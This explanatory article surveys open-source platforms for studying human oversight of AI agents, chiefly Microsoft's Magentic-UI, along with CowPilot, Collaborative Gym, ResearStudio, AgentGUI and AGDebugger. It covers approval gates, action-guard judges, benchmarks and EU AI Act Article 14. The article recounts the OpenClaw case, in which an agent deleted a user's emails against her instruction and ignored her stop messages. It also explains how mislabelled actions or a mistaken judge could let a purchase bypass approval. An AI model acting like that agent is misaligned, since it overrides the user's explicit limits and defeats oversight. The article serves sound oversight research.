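# Open research platforms for testing human oversight of AI agents

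## What an open oversight platform is and why researchers build one

An open oversight platform is an AI agent system with published code, which researchers use to study how people supervise AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file store or an email account, that takes a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, manages the text the model works from and carries out the actions the model proposes. Computer-use agents operate a browser or a desktop much as a person would, by clicking, typing and reading the screen.

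A person can evaluate a chatbot's answer before using it, but an agent may have acted before anyone looks. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, write that agents differ from older AI models because their tasks can run for hours and their actions can have effects on the world that nobody can undo. In a survey of the field, *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that a mistake that would have remained text in a chat can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer of money. They add that one checkbox, or one word in a command, can have disproportionately large consequences. Long tasks make such mistakes worse, because a person who looks away comes back to a series of finished steps, and an early error may have affected all the later ones.

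*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at the German research centre Schloss Dagstuhl, defines oversight as a person monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write in the report that oversight works only if the overseer knows what is going on, has the power to change it, keeps enough self-control and has intentions that fit the role. The first two conditions depend heavily on the software. An oversight mechanism is a feature that helps meet them by letting a person see, approve, correct or stop what an agent does.

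### The main mechanisms, on one small task

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate their mechanisms with an employee who wants a seat on the shuttle to work the next day. After the employee types the request, the agent drafts a list of steps before it uses the booking site. The employee corrects the link and specifies the pick-up spot. This is plan review, which some papers call co-planning. It takes a minute at the start, when a misunderstanding is still easy to fix.

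Once the agent starts, the employee can follow its work through live monitoring, watching the browser and a running description of each step. When the agent chooses a poor seat, the employee takes over by interrupting, clicking on a better one and handing control back. This takeover is part of what some papers call co-tasking. Before the agent makes the booking, the software stops and shows an approval prompt, which asks the employee to allow or refuse that one action. Afterwards the employee checks the finished work by reviewing the trace, the record of the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, include in the trace the planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, references and screenshots.

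These mechanisms help users catch different errors. Plan review can catch a wrong pick-up spot, but it can do little about a seat that sells out ten minutes later. If an approval prompt shows only the fare, even a careful employee will not see that the pick-up spot is wrong. Takeover does not help a user who has not noticed anything wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues base their research on the premise that users must find and identify a problem before they can correct an agent. A product can therefore offer all of these mechanisms and still leave its user unable to catch a particular mistake.

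### An instruction is not a gate

There are two ways to get an agent to ask first. The employee could type "check with me before you pay" into the chat. This adds an instruction to the text the model works from, and the model will probably follow it, but nothing in the software prevents a payment if it does not. The other way is to add a gate, which is ordinary code placed between the model's request for an action and the action itself. This is possible because a model cannot delete an email or pay a fare by itself. It produces a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a tool and the details of its use, and the harness then runs that request.

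Yan (2026) built a gate of this kind in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* It is a proxy, a small program between the agent and the service that provides the tools. When a tool call arrives, the proxy looks up the user's rules for that sort of action, then forwards the call, blocks it or prompts the user. If several rules match, it applies the strictest. If no rule matches, or the proxy cannot classify the tool with confidence, it prompts the user. The proxy enforces the rules even if the model no longer has any record of the user's wishes.

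Yan opens with an incident from February 2026 that shows what happens without an open oversight platform. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email and calendars. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. Yue then gave it access to a real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent began deleting anyway. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

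Yue's explanation was compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shortened version left out the instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* traces the weakness to the instruction's placement in the main chat, where it could be compressed along with everything else.

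Some details are less certain than the retellings suggest. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told an industry audience that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. In its message to Yue, the agent reported trashing some emails and archiving others, hundreds in total. It also wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This probably does not contradict the compaction explanation, because Yue's question had just restated the instruction, which put the text in front of the model again. A model's account of its earlier behaviour is also weak evidence of the cause.

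Under the Dagstuhl conditions, Yue could see what was happening and wanted the right thing, but she had no power over the agent until she reached the machine. A working stop command may have existed, though it would be of little use to a user who did not know about it. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters pointed out that OpenClaw has a plain "stop" message built into its code, and Yue's two orders used other wording. OpenClaw's documentation also describes a default for a single trusted user in which commands on the host machine run without approval prompts, which it presents as a deliberate choice for convenience. Users who want prompts must tighten the setting. The documentation does not show how Yue had configured the agent that day, or whether those prompts would have covered the email deletions.

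A developer can also leave out a dangerous tool, a protection that works even when nobody is watching the agent. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that Anthropic's Claude, which can now manage a Gmail inbox, asks before sending by default and can trash or archive messages but cannot permanently delete them.

Gates solve only the part of the problem that comes from forgetting. Huang (2026) points out in a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, that approval prompts deal with single operations while the harm often lies in their combined effect, so a user might approve forty-seven steps without ever seeing where they lead. A gate also leaves the decision to a person who may be tired, hurried or unsure what the prompt means. To measure how well people decide at that point, researchers need an agent they can alter.

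### What makes a system a research platform

An open oversight platform lets a researcher change one oversight mechanism while holding everything else fixed, record everything that happens, and publish the code so that others can repeat the work.

In the shuttle example, a researcher who wants to learn whether plan review prevents wrong bookings gives two groups the same agent, model and booking site, but lets only one group edit the plan. If the model or screen layout also differs, any of these differences could explain a gap between the groups. The log has to record both what the agent did and what the person clicked, edited or ignored. Otherwise, the researcher can't distinguish an error the person missed from one that never appeared on the screen. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft Research system that Mozannar and colleagues describe, fits the definition because researchers can switch its plan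 review, takeover and approval prompts on or off separately, it stores the interactions in a database, and its code is public.

Studies do not always meet this standard. Yan compared three permission designs with 113 participants, but the designs differed in several ways, so Yan treats each as a whole and does not credit any single feature with the result. This limitation is common, and it means a developer can learn which design did better but not which part of it was responsible.

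Public code matters more in this field than in slower ones. Mozannar and colleagues ran their evaluations in April and May 2025 on GPT-4o and o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. Other researchers can check whether the results still hold by rerunning the tests with a current model, using the same system. Working agents are also fairly recent. Earlier researchers often had to rely on Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a person produced what looked like the system's output.

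Capability benchmarks measure how well an agent completes tasks, usually without a person overseeing it. GAIA, a widely used one, has 465 questions that may require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. It is scored by comparing the agent's final answer with a stored one, and no person takes part. To run Magentic-UI on benchmarks like this, Mozannar and colleagues had to remove the user from the system and approve every action automatically, which disabled the features they had built it to study. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues find that most agent benchmarks measure agents working alone, though some include real or simulated users. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) similarly says that much of the wider literature is about models, benchmarks and test environments, and that the experience of the person using the agent gets less attention. A better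 benchmark score means the agent fails less often, but it doesn't show whether a person would notice the failures that remain.

Commercial agents have approval gates, some of them elaborate. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, has rules to allow, ask about or deny particular commands and files. But the vendor controls how the approval screen looks and when it changes, and outside researchers usually cannot replace that screen while keeping the rest of the product the same. Open code alone is not enough to make an agent a research platform either. OpenClaw's source is public, but its developers built it as a personal assistant, so a researcher would have to add experimental controls and logging before running comparisons with it.

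### Why anyone needs the evidence

Experience with earlier AI systems gives reason to doubt that having a person watch an agent makes it safer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the stronger of the two would have done alone. People accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Agents may or may not follow the same pattern. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* lists among the open problems how people can step in efficiently without watching constantly, and which safeguards protect them without making them verify every action.

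Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Private end-users have no obligation under the Act to carry out oversight, as legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at the Dagstuhl seminar, so a case like Yue's personal inbox illustrates a risk of the technology but does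 not breach Article 14.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is meant to turn Article 14 into working requirements.

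Article 14 requires effective oversight but leaves open what counts as effective. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the provision as functional and relatively non-prescriptive, and argues that it presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer, the easy way to comply, would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) objects to relying on people to react once an agent is already at work, and proposes making oversight anticipatory as well.

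Those arguments are about how people will behave in front of a screen, so experiments can test them. A platform could give one group a stop button, another a plan to review and a third a prompt for every click, then count the harmful actions that get through in each group. The Dagstuhl participants discussed such comparative studies as a way to evaluate oversight, measuring, for example, how often people detect a wrong output and how often they then override it. Article 14 does not require these experiments, and a good result in one would not prove that a product complies.

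## How Magentic-UI puts a person in control of an agent

Magentic-UI is the open oversight platform with the fullest public documentation. Microsoft Research released it in 2025. It adapts Magentic-One, the lab's earlier group of agents that completed tasks alone, so that a user can take part. Mozannar and colleagues divide the system into three parts: a group of AI agents that does the work, a web page that shows the work to the user, and a program behind the page that starts a new group of agents for each session and keeps the records. The page has a chat column beside a live view of the agents' browser. A user can run several sessions at once, and a red dot marks any session that needs a reply.

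### The agents, and the user's place among them

The lead agent, called the Orchestrator, discusses the task with the user, writes the plan, assigns the steps and checks progress. Three other agents do most of the practical work.

WebSurfer is a language model that operates a browser through a set of tools, each of which performs one action, such as a click or a scroll. It can take several actions for a single request before it reports back with a list of what it did and a screenshot. Coder writes and runs Python or shell code, and can try up to three times to correct code that fails. FileSurfer finds files, converts them into a text format and answers questions about them. Developers can add more agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software.

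The browser and the code run inside Docker containers, which are isolated environments on the user's computer, so a mistake is less likely to damage the rest of the machine. The browser also starts without the user's saved logins.

The list of agents also includes the user, under the name UserProxy. Like the other agents, UserProxy has a short text description, and the Orchestrator can assign it a step just as it can assign one to Coder. The user's replies then come back as if another agent had sent them. Researchers can easily change the user's role by editing the description, or remove the user by deleting one entry from the list.

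### From a request to an accepted plan

If a request is too vague, the Orchestrator asks a question before it plans anything. Otherwise it drafts a plan, sometimes after searching the web or looking up a similar plan from an earlier session. Every step in a plan has the same three fields: the name of an agent, a title and some details. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer use, for which the plan has two steps:

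| Agent name | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Find the latest papers | Search a paper archive by keyword and collect information about each paper |
| Coder | Create the spreadsheet | Include the title, authors, date, abstract and link |

The user can rewrite, add, delete, or reorder steps in the plan, or describe the changes in the chat. The Orchestrator then produces an updated plan for the user to review. This repeats until the user presses the accept button or types "accept", and the agents start work only after that.

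Mozannar and colleagues chose plain-language steps because users can read and edit them easily. This format cannot include branches or parallel steps as a computer program could, but fewer people could check a plan written as a program.

The plans are also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, although a single step can involve many clicks. They found that agents often did more within a step than its description called for, and an agent that hits an error can change its approach within the step without going back to the Orchestrator. A user who accepts a plan has therefore agreed to a general direction without seeing the individual actions that will follow.

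After a task, the user can ask the system to save the session as a plan for similar tasks. Users can also upload their own plans. Researchers could use a saved or uploaded plan to start every study participant with the same plan, including the same deliberate mistake, whereas newly generated plans might differ between participants.

### The execution loop

Once the user accepts the plan, the Orchestrator works through it in a loop. At the start of each round it writes a progress ledger, a structured note that covers four things:

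- whether the current step is complete, with a reason
- whether the plan needs to change, with a reason
- the next instruction, and which agent should receive it
- a summary of the information gathered so far

Ordinary code then acts on the ledger. If the plan needs to change, the code switches back to planning, and the Orchestrator drafts a new plan for the user to approve. If the plan still holds and the current step is complete, the code moves on to the next step, or asks for a final answer when no steps remain. Otherwise, the named agent receives its instruction for the current step, and the Orchestrator writes a new ledger when the result arrives.

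In the spreadsheet example, if WebSurfer finds that the paper archive is offline, the ledger should trigger a new plan, and the user would see a proposal to search somewhere else. If WebSurfer returns a list of papers, the ledger should mark the step as complete and pass the list to Coder.

The code follows the ledger exactly, but a language model fills in the ledger. If WebSurfer collects only the first page of results and the Orchestrator marks the step as complete, Coder will build a tidy spreadsheet with most of the papers missing. The Orchestrator won't ask the user to approve a new plan, because it has not detected the error.

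In the benchmark runs, how well the agent could tell whether it had succeeded seemed to depend a good deal on the task. In WebGames, a set of browser puzzles, a page displays a password when the agent succeeds, so the agent can tell whether it has finished. Magentic-UI changed its plan in 52.9% of those tasks, which is roughly the share that it failed. GAIA questions give no such signal, so the agent has to decide for itself when to stop. Running time gives the user a weak clue that a run is failing. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237.

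### When the agent asks for help

The UserProxy description largely determines when the Orchestrator asks the user for input. According to the description, the user made the original request and shares WebSurfer's browser, but cannot write or run code. The Orchestrator may ask the user to clarify the task. It may also ask for help when stuck, but it should do its best with the other agents first. The description lists solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, as one way the user can help.

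Small details in this description affect how the system behaves. Because of the line about code, the Orchestrator should not give a programming step to the user, even if the user is a professional programmer. A researcher who wanted the system to ask more questions could delete only the sentence about trying the other agents first. It would be hard to predict how many more questions would follow, because the description is an instruction rather than a gate, in the terms used earlier, and a model has to interpret the new wording.

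Mozannar and colleagues arrived at the description's wording by using the system informally. They say it is hard to optimise because no data exist on the right moment to interrupt someone. With their wording, the Orchestrator asked for help in at most 10% of tasks when a language model took the user's place. So few interruptions may be pleasant for the user, but they offer little protection when an agent makes a mistake without getting stuck.

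Users can interrupt the agent without waiting for it to ask a question. They can press a pause button or click on the live browser, which gives them control immediately. The page then shows a reminder to tell the agent about any changes they made before it resumes.

### The action guard, followed through one purchase

Magentic-UI uses an action guard to screen actions before they run. The developer labels each type of action in advance to indicate whether its effects can be undone, and the guard checks this label.

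| Label | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action runs |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language-model judge decides whether to ask the user |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must accept or deny the action |

The middle label is necessary because one type of action can have very different effects. A click has the same label whether it opens a menu or spends money.

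The judge is a separate request to a language model. It receives the proposed action, the session history and four questions about the action: whether it could affect someone's safety or security, whether it could be hard to undo, whether it could affect data, privacy or the system's state, and whether it could affect other people. If the answer to any of them is yes, the user has to approve the action. The instructions also tell the judge to require approval when it is unsure. It replies with only a single YES or NO, so researchers who later find a mistake have no explanation from the judge to examine.

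Mozannar and colleagues mention a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The Orchestrator plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger, so they correct the plan and accept it. WebSurfer opens the site and scrolls down, which needs no approval. It then clicks on a product category. Clicks have the label "maybe", so the judge reviews this one and will probably let it through.

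It is less clear whether adding the charger to the cart needs approval, since the user can easily remove it. When twelve people tried the system, the guard did ask for approval at this step, and half of them thought the prompt was unnecessary. Typing a card number and clicking "Place order" should both require approval, because the judge's instructions list sensitive information and purchases as reasons to ask. The user sees the prompt and accepts or denies the order.

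A wrong label could let the order through without any prompt. Suppose a developer marks all key presses as never irreversible because most are harmless. On some checkout pages, pressing Enter submits the form. If WebSurfer pressed Enter while trying to move to the next field, the shop would receive the order before the judge or the user had seen the action. Labels can also be stricter than necessary. Microsoft Research gives closing a browser tab as an example of an irreversible action, although a user could often reopen the page.

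A wrong judgment would have the same result. For example, if the last button on a checkout page is labelled "Continue", the judge could mistake it for a step to the next page and answer NO, and the click would run. The containers helped to block all 24 staged attacks in a security test by Mozannar and colleagues, but they can't stop a purchase, because the charge happens on the shop's computers. A browser without saved logins or card details helps only until the user enters a card number.

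The judge's instructions are also unclear in places. They require Coder to get approval to create files "that were not approved", but a few lines later they list creating files among the actions that need no approval. Presumably the difference is whether the user has already agreed to the file, which the judge has to infer from the session history.

A user who doesn't trust the labels or the judge can set the guard to ask before every action. The guard then relies on neither, but it prompts the user for every click and scroll, and the user may well stop reading the prompts.

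### What researchers can change

One of the three switches lets a plan proceed without the user's acceptance, another removes UserProxy from the list of agents, and the third approves every action automatically. Mozannar and colleagues did not compare the eight possible combinations of these settings in a study with people.

The switches are fairly coarse. Removing UserProxy prevents the Orchestrator from requesting help, but this is quite different from a user spotting a problem and taking over the browser. To study takeover on its own, a researcher would probably have to change more of the code. Plan review has a similar complication. The user reviews the plan before work begins and again whenever the Orchestrator proposes a change, so a researcher studying early review has to decide how to handle the later reviews.

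Ordinary users cannot turn off all supervision from the web page. The fully autonomous mode exists only in the code. Mozannar and colleagues warn in the project's transparency note that this mode lacks some of the normal version's safeguards and has not gone through the same safety tests, and they advise using it only for evaluation.

Magentic-UI keeps a database of interactions on the user's machine and periodically saves the agents' internal state, so a user can resume an interrupted session. In principle, a researcher could use a saved state to start every participant at the same point in a half-finished task, just after the agent has made an error. Researchers studying how people take over from the agent would first need to check that the database records what users do in the browser as well as what they type in the chat.

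Researchers can also change the language model used by each component. The setup file in Microsoft's *Magentic-UI 0.1.6*, dated 29 November 2025 on PyPI, the public index of Python software, has separate entries for the Orchestrator, WebSurfer, Coder, FileSurfer and the action guard's judge. A researcher can therefore keep the same agents and test several judges to see which one misses the fewest harmful clicks.

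The example file in those release notes instead assigns one small model, Fara-7B, to every role, so the model that proposes a click also judges whether the click needs approval. If Fara-7B mistakes an order button for a link when acting as WebSurfer, it may make the same mistake when it judges the click. A different model in the judge's role might catch the error, though two models can make the same mistake.

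### Benchmark scores from 2025

Mozannar and colleagues ran the autonomous version on four benchmarks to check whether the changes made for users had weakened the underlying agent. They compared their results with scores that other developers had published by 6 July 2025.

| Benchmark | Magentic-UI | Model | Best other system listed | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 300 test questions | 42.5% | o4-mini | 80.0% | 92.0% |
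| AssistantBench, 181 test questions that need long web searches | 27.6% | o4-mini | 28.3% | not given |
| WebVoyager, 643 tasks on live websites | 82.2% | o4-mini | 89.1% | not given |
| WebGames, 53 browser puzzles | 45.5% | o4-mini or GPT-4o | 43.1% | 95.7% |

Magentic-UI roughly matched Magentic-One on GAIA and AssistantBench, so the added controls do not seem to have made the agent less capable. Even at the time, Magentic-UI scored far below the best systems on GAIA.

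Some of these scores come from versions of the system with fewer agents. For WebVoyager, Mozannar and colleagues ran WebSurfer without the other working agents, updated the dates in some tasks, and used a GPT-4-based judge to decide whether each task had succeeded. They note that other developers run this benchmark differently, which makes small gaps between systems hard to interpret. For WebGames, the team used a reduced set of agents with two extra browser tools. They list the model as o4-mini in the main results but as GPT-4o in a note.

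Magentic-UI's score on WebVoyager rose from 72.2% with GPT-4o to 82.2% with o4-mini. The scores are now mainly useful as a record of how capable the agent was when Mozannar and colleagues ran their other studies. A user has many chances to help an agent that fails more than half of its GAIA questions, and would have fewer with a better agent.

### The move to MagenticLite

Microsoft Research announced a successor, MagenticLite, on 21 May 2026. The new system relies on small models that could eventually run on users' own computers, according to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*. MagenticBrain, with 14 billion parameters, plans the work, writes code and hands browser tasks to Fara1.5, which comes in three sizes. The largest Fara1.5 model completed more than 90% of the 300 web tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. Mozannar and colleagues did not use that benchmark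 in 2025, so their scores can't be directly compared with this result.

MagenticLite keeps the live view, takeover and approval prompts, but it plans step by step as the task proceeds. Microsoft Research's list of features carried over from Magentic-UI does not include accepting a full plan, although the current project page from Mozannar and colleagues still lists co-planning. The same page mentions Sentinel Steps, a feature for tasks in which an agent has to monitor something for a long time.

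Microsoft Research has also changed how approval works, training Fara1.5 to recognise "critical points", such as payments and logins, and pause there for the user. The same model therefore operates the browser and flags its own risky actions, whereas the original action guard used labels set by developers and a judge that could be a different model. After seeing the earlier Fara-7B in real use, Microsoft Research adjusted the training so that pauses would no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. Researchers can't reverse that kind of adjustment by editing a prompt. Code in the software around the models separately checks for critical actions, and the documentation lists a setting for tool approval.

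MagenticLite also relies on compaction, which summarizes earlier text, because small models handle long texts poorly. Summer Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her instruction to OpenClaw. Compaction should not remove a trained habit of pausing before payments, but it might drop a user's own request, such as "don't contact this supplier".

According to Microsoft's *MagenticLite*, the project's guide for new users, the main code now contains version 0.2, but the older design, version 0.1, which Microsoft optimised for larger models, is still available on a separate branch. Both carry the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use and change the code. Version 0.1 is the right choice for a team that wants to repeat the 2025 experiments or study how people review a complete plan before work starts.

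## Other platform designs and what each makes testable

Magentic-UI combines plan review, takeover and approval prompts. Other platforms give people control at different moments, from just before a single click to long after a run has failed. The timing matters because researchers can study only the decisions a platform lets people make.

### Just before each action

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that lets a user and an agent share the work on a website. The agent proposes its next step, highlights the button or text box it would use, and gives a short reason. It then carries out the step unless the user rejects it or pauses the agent within five seconds.

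Magentic-UI's action guard waits for the user's answer, whereas CowPilot treats five seconds of silence as consent. A user who looks away for half a minute could return to find several steps finished. Huq and colleagues deliberately designed CowPilot to require constant watching, though they would like a later version to identify critical steps and ask for attention only at those. They also warn that an agent might confirm a payment without explicit consent. The timer offers little protection against that if the user isn't watching.

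After a pause, CowPilot's extension records what the user clicks and types. Typing one word can produce a separate event for every key, so GPT-4o merges the raw events into the same short list of actions that the agent uses. When the user presses resume, the agent receives this cleaned history and can continue without repeating the user's work. Magentic-UI instead reminds users to describe their changes. CowPilot's method saves users that effort, but GPT-4o also discards mouse movements that look meaningless, so a researcher studying hesitation would need to keep the raw events.

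Huq and colleagues tried the system on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses self-hosted websites. Three of the authors acted as the users.

| Who did the tasks | Success rate | Agent steps per task | Human steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
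| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, a little human help was very effective. With the much weaker Llama model, the pair did worse than a person alone, although the person still did fewer of the steps. The differences are small, they come from 27 tasks, and both models are now old. The users also knew the system well, so ordinary users might do much worse than 95%. Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the conditions may have affected the comparison.

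CowPilot is useful for studying when a watching user steps in. A researcher could plant a wrong suggestion and count how many people stop it within five seconds. It is less useful for studying plan review, because the user judges one step at a time. When a step runs without objection, the researcher also can't tell from the log whether the user agreed with it or never looked.

It is unclear how much other teams can change the system. Huq and colleagues link to a code page at the start of their paper, but near the end they say they are releasing only the finished extension and withholding the code until they have done a larger user study. A team that wants a different timer would need to check what the code page contains before planning a study.

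CowPilot relies on the user to notice trouble. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate professional software, has one mode that works this way and another in which the agent asks for help. In the first, a human expert watches the agent and takes over after a serious error or before an action that may be irreversible. In the second, the agent has a tool for requesting help, and must state why it is stuck and what it needs. Running the same tasks in both modes could show which errors people notice and agents don't.

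### While both are working

In CowPilot, the user and agent take turns. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a user and an agent work at the same time in a shared workspace, such as a travel itinerary that either can edit.

The platform is built around one function call, `env.step(role, action)`. Here "env" is the environment, the program that holds the task and its current state. In most test environments for agents, only one party acts, so the program needs to know only the action. Shao and colleagues added the role, which identifies whether the person or the agent is acting. The call updates the workspace and returns four items:

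- the observation, meaning what there is to see after the action
- a reward, which is a score for the result
- a marker for whether the task has ended
- a marker for whether the change is private

The last item determines who learns about the change. In the travel task, search results are private to whoever ran the search, while the itinerary is public. In the data-analysis task, the person and the agent share everything, including the table and the notebook where code runs. A researcher could use this setting to study monitoring, for example by making the agent's searches public for half the participants and checking whether those participants catch more bad hotel choices.

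Each party also has two collaboration acts, which do not change the work. `SendTeammateMessage` sends a message, and the sender can send another without waiting for a reply. `WaitTeammateContinue` signals that a party is still present but is leaving the next move to the other.

Without turns, an agent needs some way to find out that something has changed. A person can glance at the screen at any time, but a model only runs when the software calls it. The platform therefore sends notifications after four kinds of event:

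| Event | Who receives a notification |
|---|---|
| A change to a shared part of the workspace | Everyone |
| A change to a private part | Only the party it belongs to |
| A new message | Its recipients |
| No activity for a set time | Everyone |

Suppose a user asks for a five-day trip to Vancouver. The agent searches for hotels and gets a private notification with the results. It adds a hotel to the itinerary, and both parties get a notification. While the agent looks for restaurants, the user swaps the hotel for a cheaper one and writes that they don't want to rent a car. The agent receives both updates and should adjust its search. If it finishes and the user has gone quiet, the inactivity notification lets it ask whether anything is missing.

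Collaborative Gym (2025) doesn't force people and agents to take turns, so researchers can use it to study whether an agent notices a correction made in the middle of its work, and when it should speak up. The interaction rules are also easy to vary. Shao and colleagues built a version that forced turns but kept the agent identical, and people preferred working without turns in 70% of comparisons, with a sample of 20 for each of two tasks. The package documentation includes a measure called controlled autonomy, which counts the confirmation questions the user answered and the times the user told the agent to stop. In August 2026, the Collaborative Gym team released a set of recorded sessions and a module for rating how well agents and people collaborate.

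A "stop" message in this system is an instruction to the agent and does not block its actions. Since every action goes through `env.step`, a researcher could add code there to block certain agent actions. The three original tasks (travel plans, literature reviews and data analysis) involve few dangerous actions to block, but contributors have since added others, including computer-use tasks.

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) is an agent for long research tasks that gives the user control through documents. It has a planner and an executor. The planner keeps its steps in a file called TODO.md, which the user can open and edit during the run. The user can also change code or data files, run commands and roll a file back to an earlier version.

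Magentic-UI users accept a plan before work starts and review it again only when the agent proposes a change, while ResearStudio users can change the plan at any time. If the third of eight steps turns up a retracted study, a ResearStudio user can pause the agent, delete the steps that depend on that study and resume. A researcher could compare the two arrangements by letting one group edit the plan only at the start and another throughout. The second group would also have to keep watching the agent, which Yang and Weng acknowledge can be mentally demanding.

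ResearStudio pauses an agent by holding back all calls to the language models, so the agent cannot make new decisions. This may not stop a script that is already running, so researchers should check whether it does. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) treats this as a general problem with interruption, because a system might abort at once, finish the current step or try to undo it, and the user's safety can depend on which it does.

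Yang and Weng leave browser control off by default because their planner overused it. This keeps most of the agent's work in files, where mistakes are easy to reverse, so the default setup is poorly suited to studying purchases or account changes. They tested the system on GAIA in 2025 without human intervention. They report an average of 70.9% in their text, which would beat a rival system, but 69.7% in their table, which would only tie with it. Neither figure measures whether human intervention helps, which they list as future work.

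### Several agents at once, and a model as supervisor

The systems above show one agent's work in its own interface. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate interface that runs on the user's computer and displays agents from more than one harness. It mainly supports Hermes, an open-source agent, with experimental support for the software behind Claude Code. Each agent appears as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office, and the user can open a desk to see that agent's steps, files, timing and technical log.

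Users can steer an agent by sending a direct message, which interrupts its current turn, or by editing the task description, which the agent reviews after finishing that turn. They can also move a stalled task to a stronger model. A researcher could use these options to study how many agents one person can supervise before missing problems, or whether a delayed correction works as well as an immediate one. Saved desks include the files as well as the trace, so every participant could start from the same half-finished job.

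AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that audits the other agents. It breaks a task into criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and the files, and judges each criterion. If something is missing, it sends the agent back to work with a report. The manager runs when the user asks for an audit, or at set intervals once an agent has gone idle. It can catch unfinished work, but it is poorly suited to stopping a harmful action during a run.

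Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on an invented patient record of 98 files, from which agents had to produce 15 documents. The workers were four small Qwen3.5 models, and the manager was a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. Each worker model did 50 runs, with one audit after an incomplete attempt.

| Worker model, in parameters | Completion before the audit | Completion after the audit |
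|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained most, probably because it tended to write file locations in a form that the sandbox rejected. Some of its documents therefore didn't appear until the audit flagged them as missing. The scoring program checked only whether the documents existed, so a table with wrong totals could still pass. Because Zhao and colleagues compared the same runs before and after the audit, some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt. A useful control would be to send the message "check your work and continue" without an audit.

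No person took part in this experiment. Zhao and colleagues separately tested how quickly eight people could find information in a trace, but they have not yet tested people steering agents live.

### After a run has failed

Tools for developers allow much finer control, though usually after something has gone wrong. *AutoGen Studio* (Dibia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a drag-and-drop program for assembling teams of agents from models, tools and instructions. Developers can watch messages arrive during a run and afterwards see the cost, the number of messages and which tool calls failed. These records help a developer find an expensive or broken component, but they do not show whether a user would have noticed the fault.

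AGDebugger goes further by letting a developer edit earlier messages in a run. Epperson, Bansal and colleagues built it because existing tools, including AutoGen Studio, didn't let developers pause, rewind or edit agents during a run (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025). AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message. When the developer edits an old message, it restores the state from that point and starts a new branch, keeping the original for comparison.

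Suppose a lead agent told a browsing agent to "find the player's statistics", and the browsing agent read the wrong row of a table. The developer can change the message to "sort the table by walks, then read the top row" and rerun the steps that follow. If the answer is now right, the vague message was probably the problem, though one successful rerun is weak evidence because the same model can behave differently each time. Epperson and colleagues list judging whether an edit had any effect as a remaining challenge.

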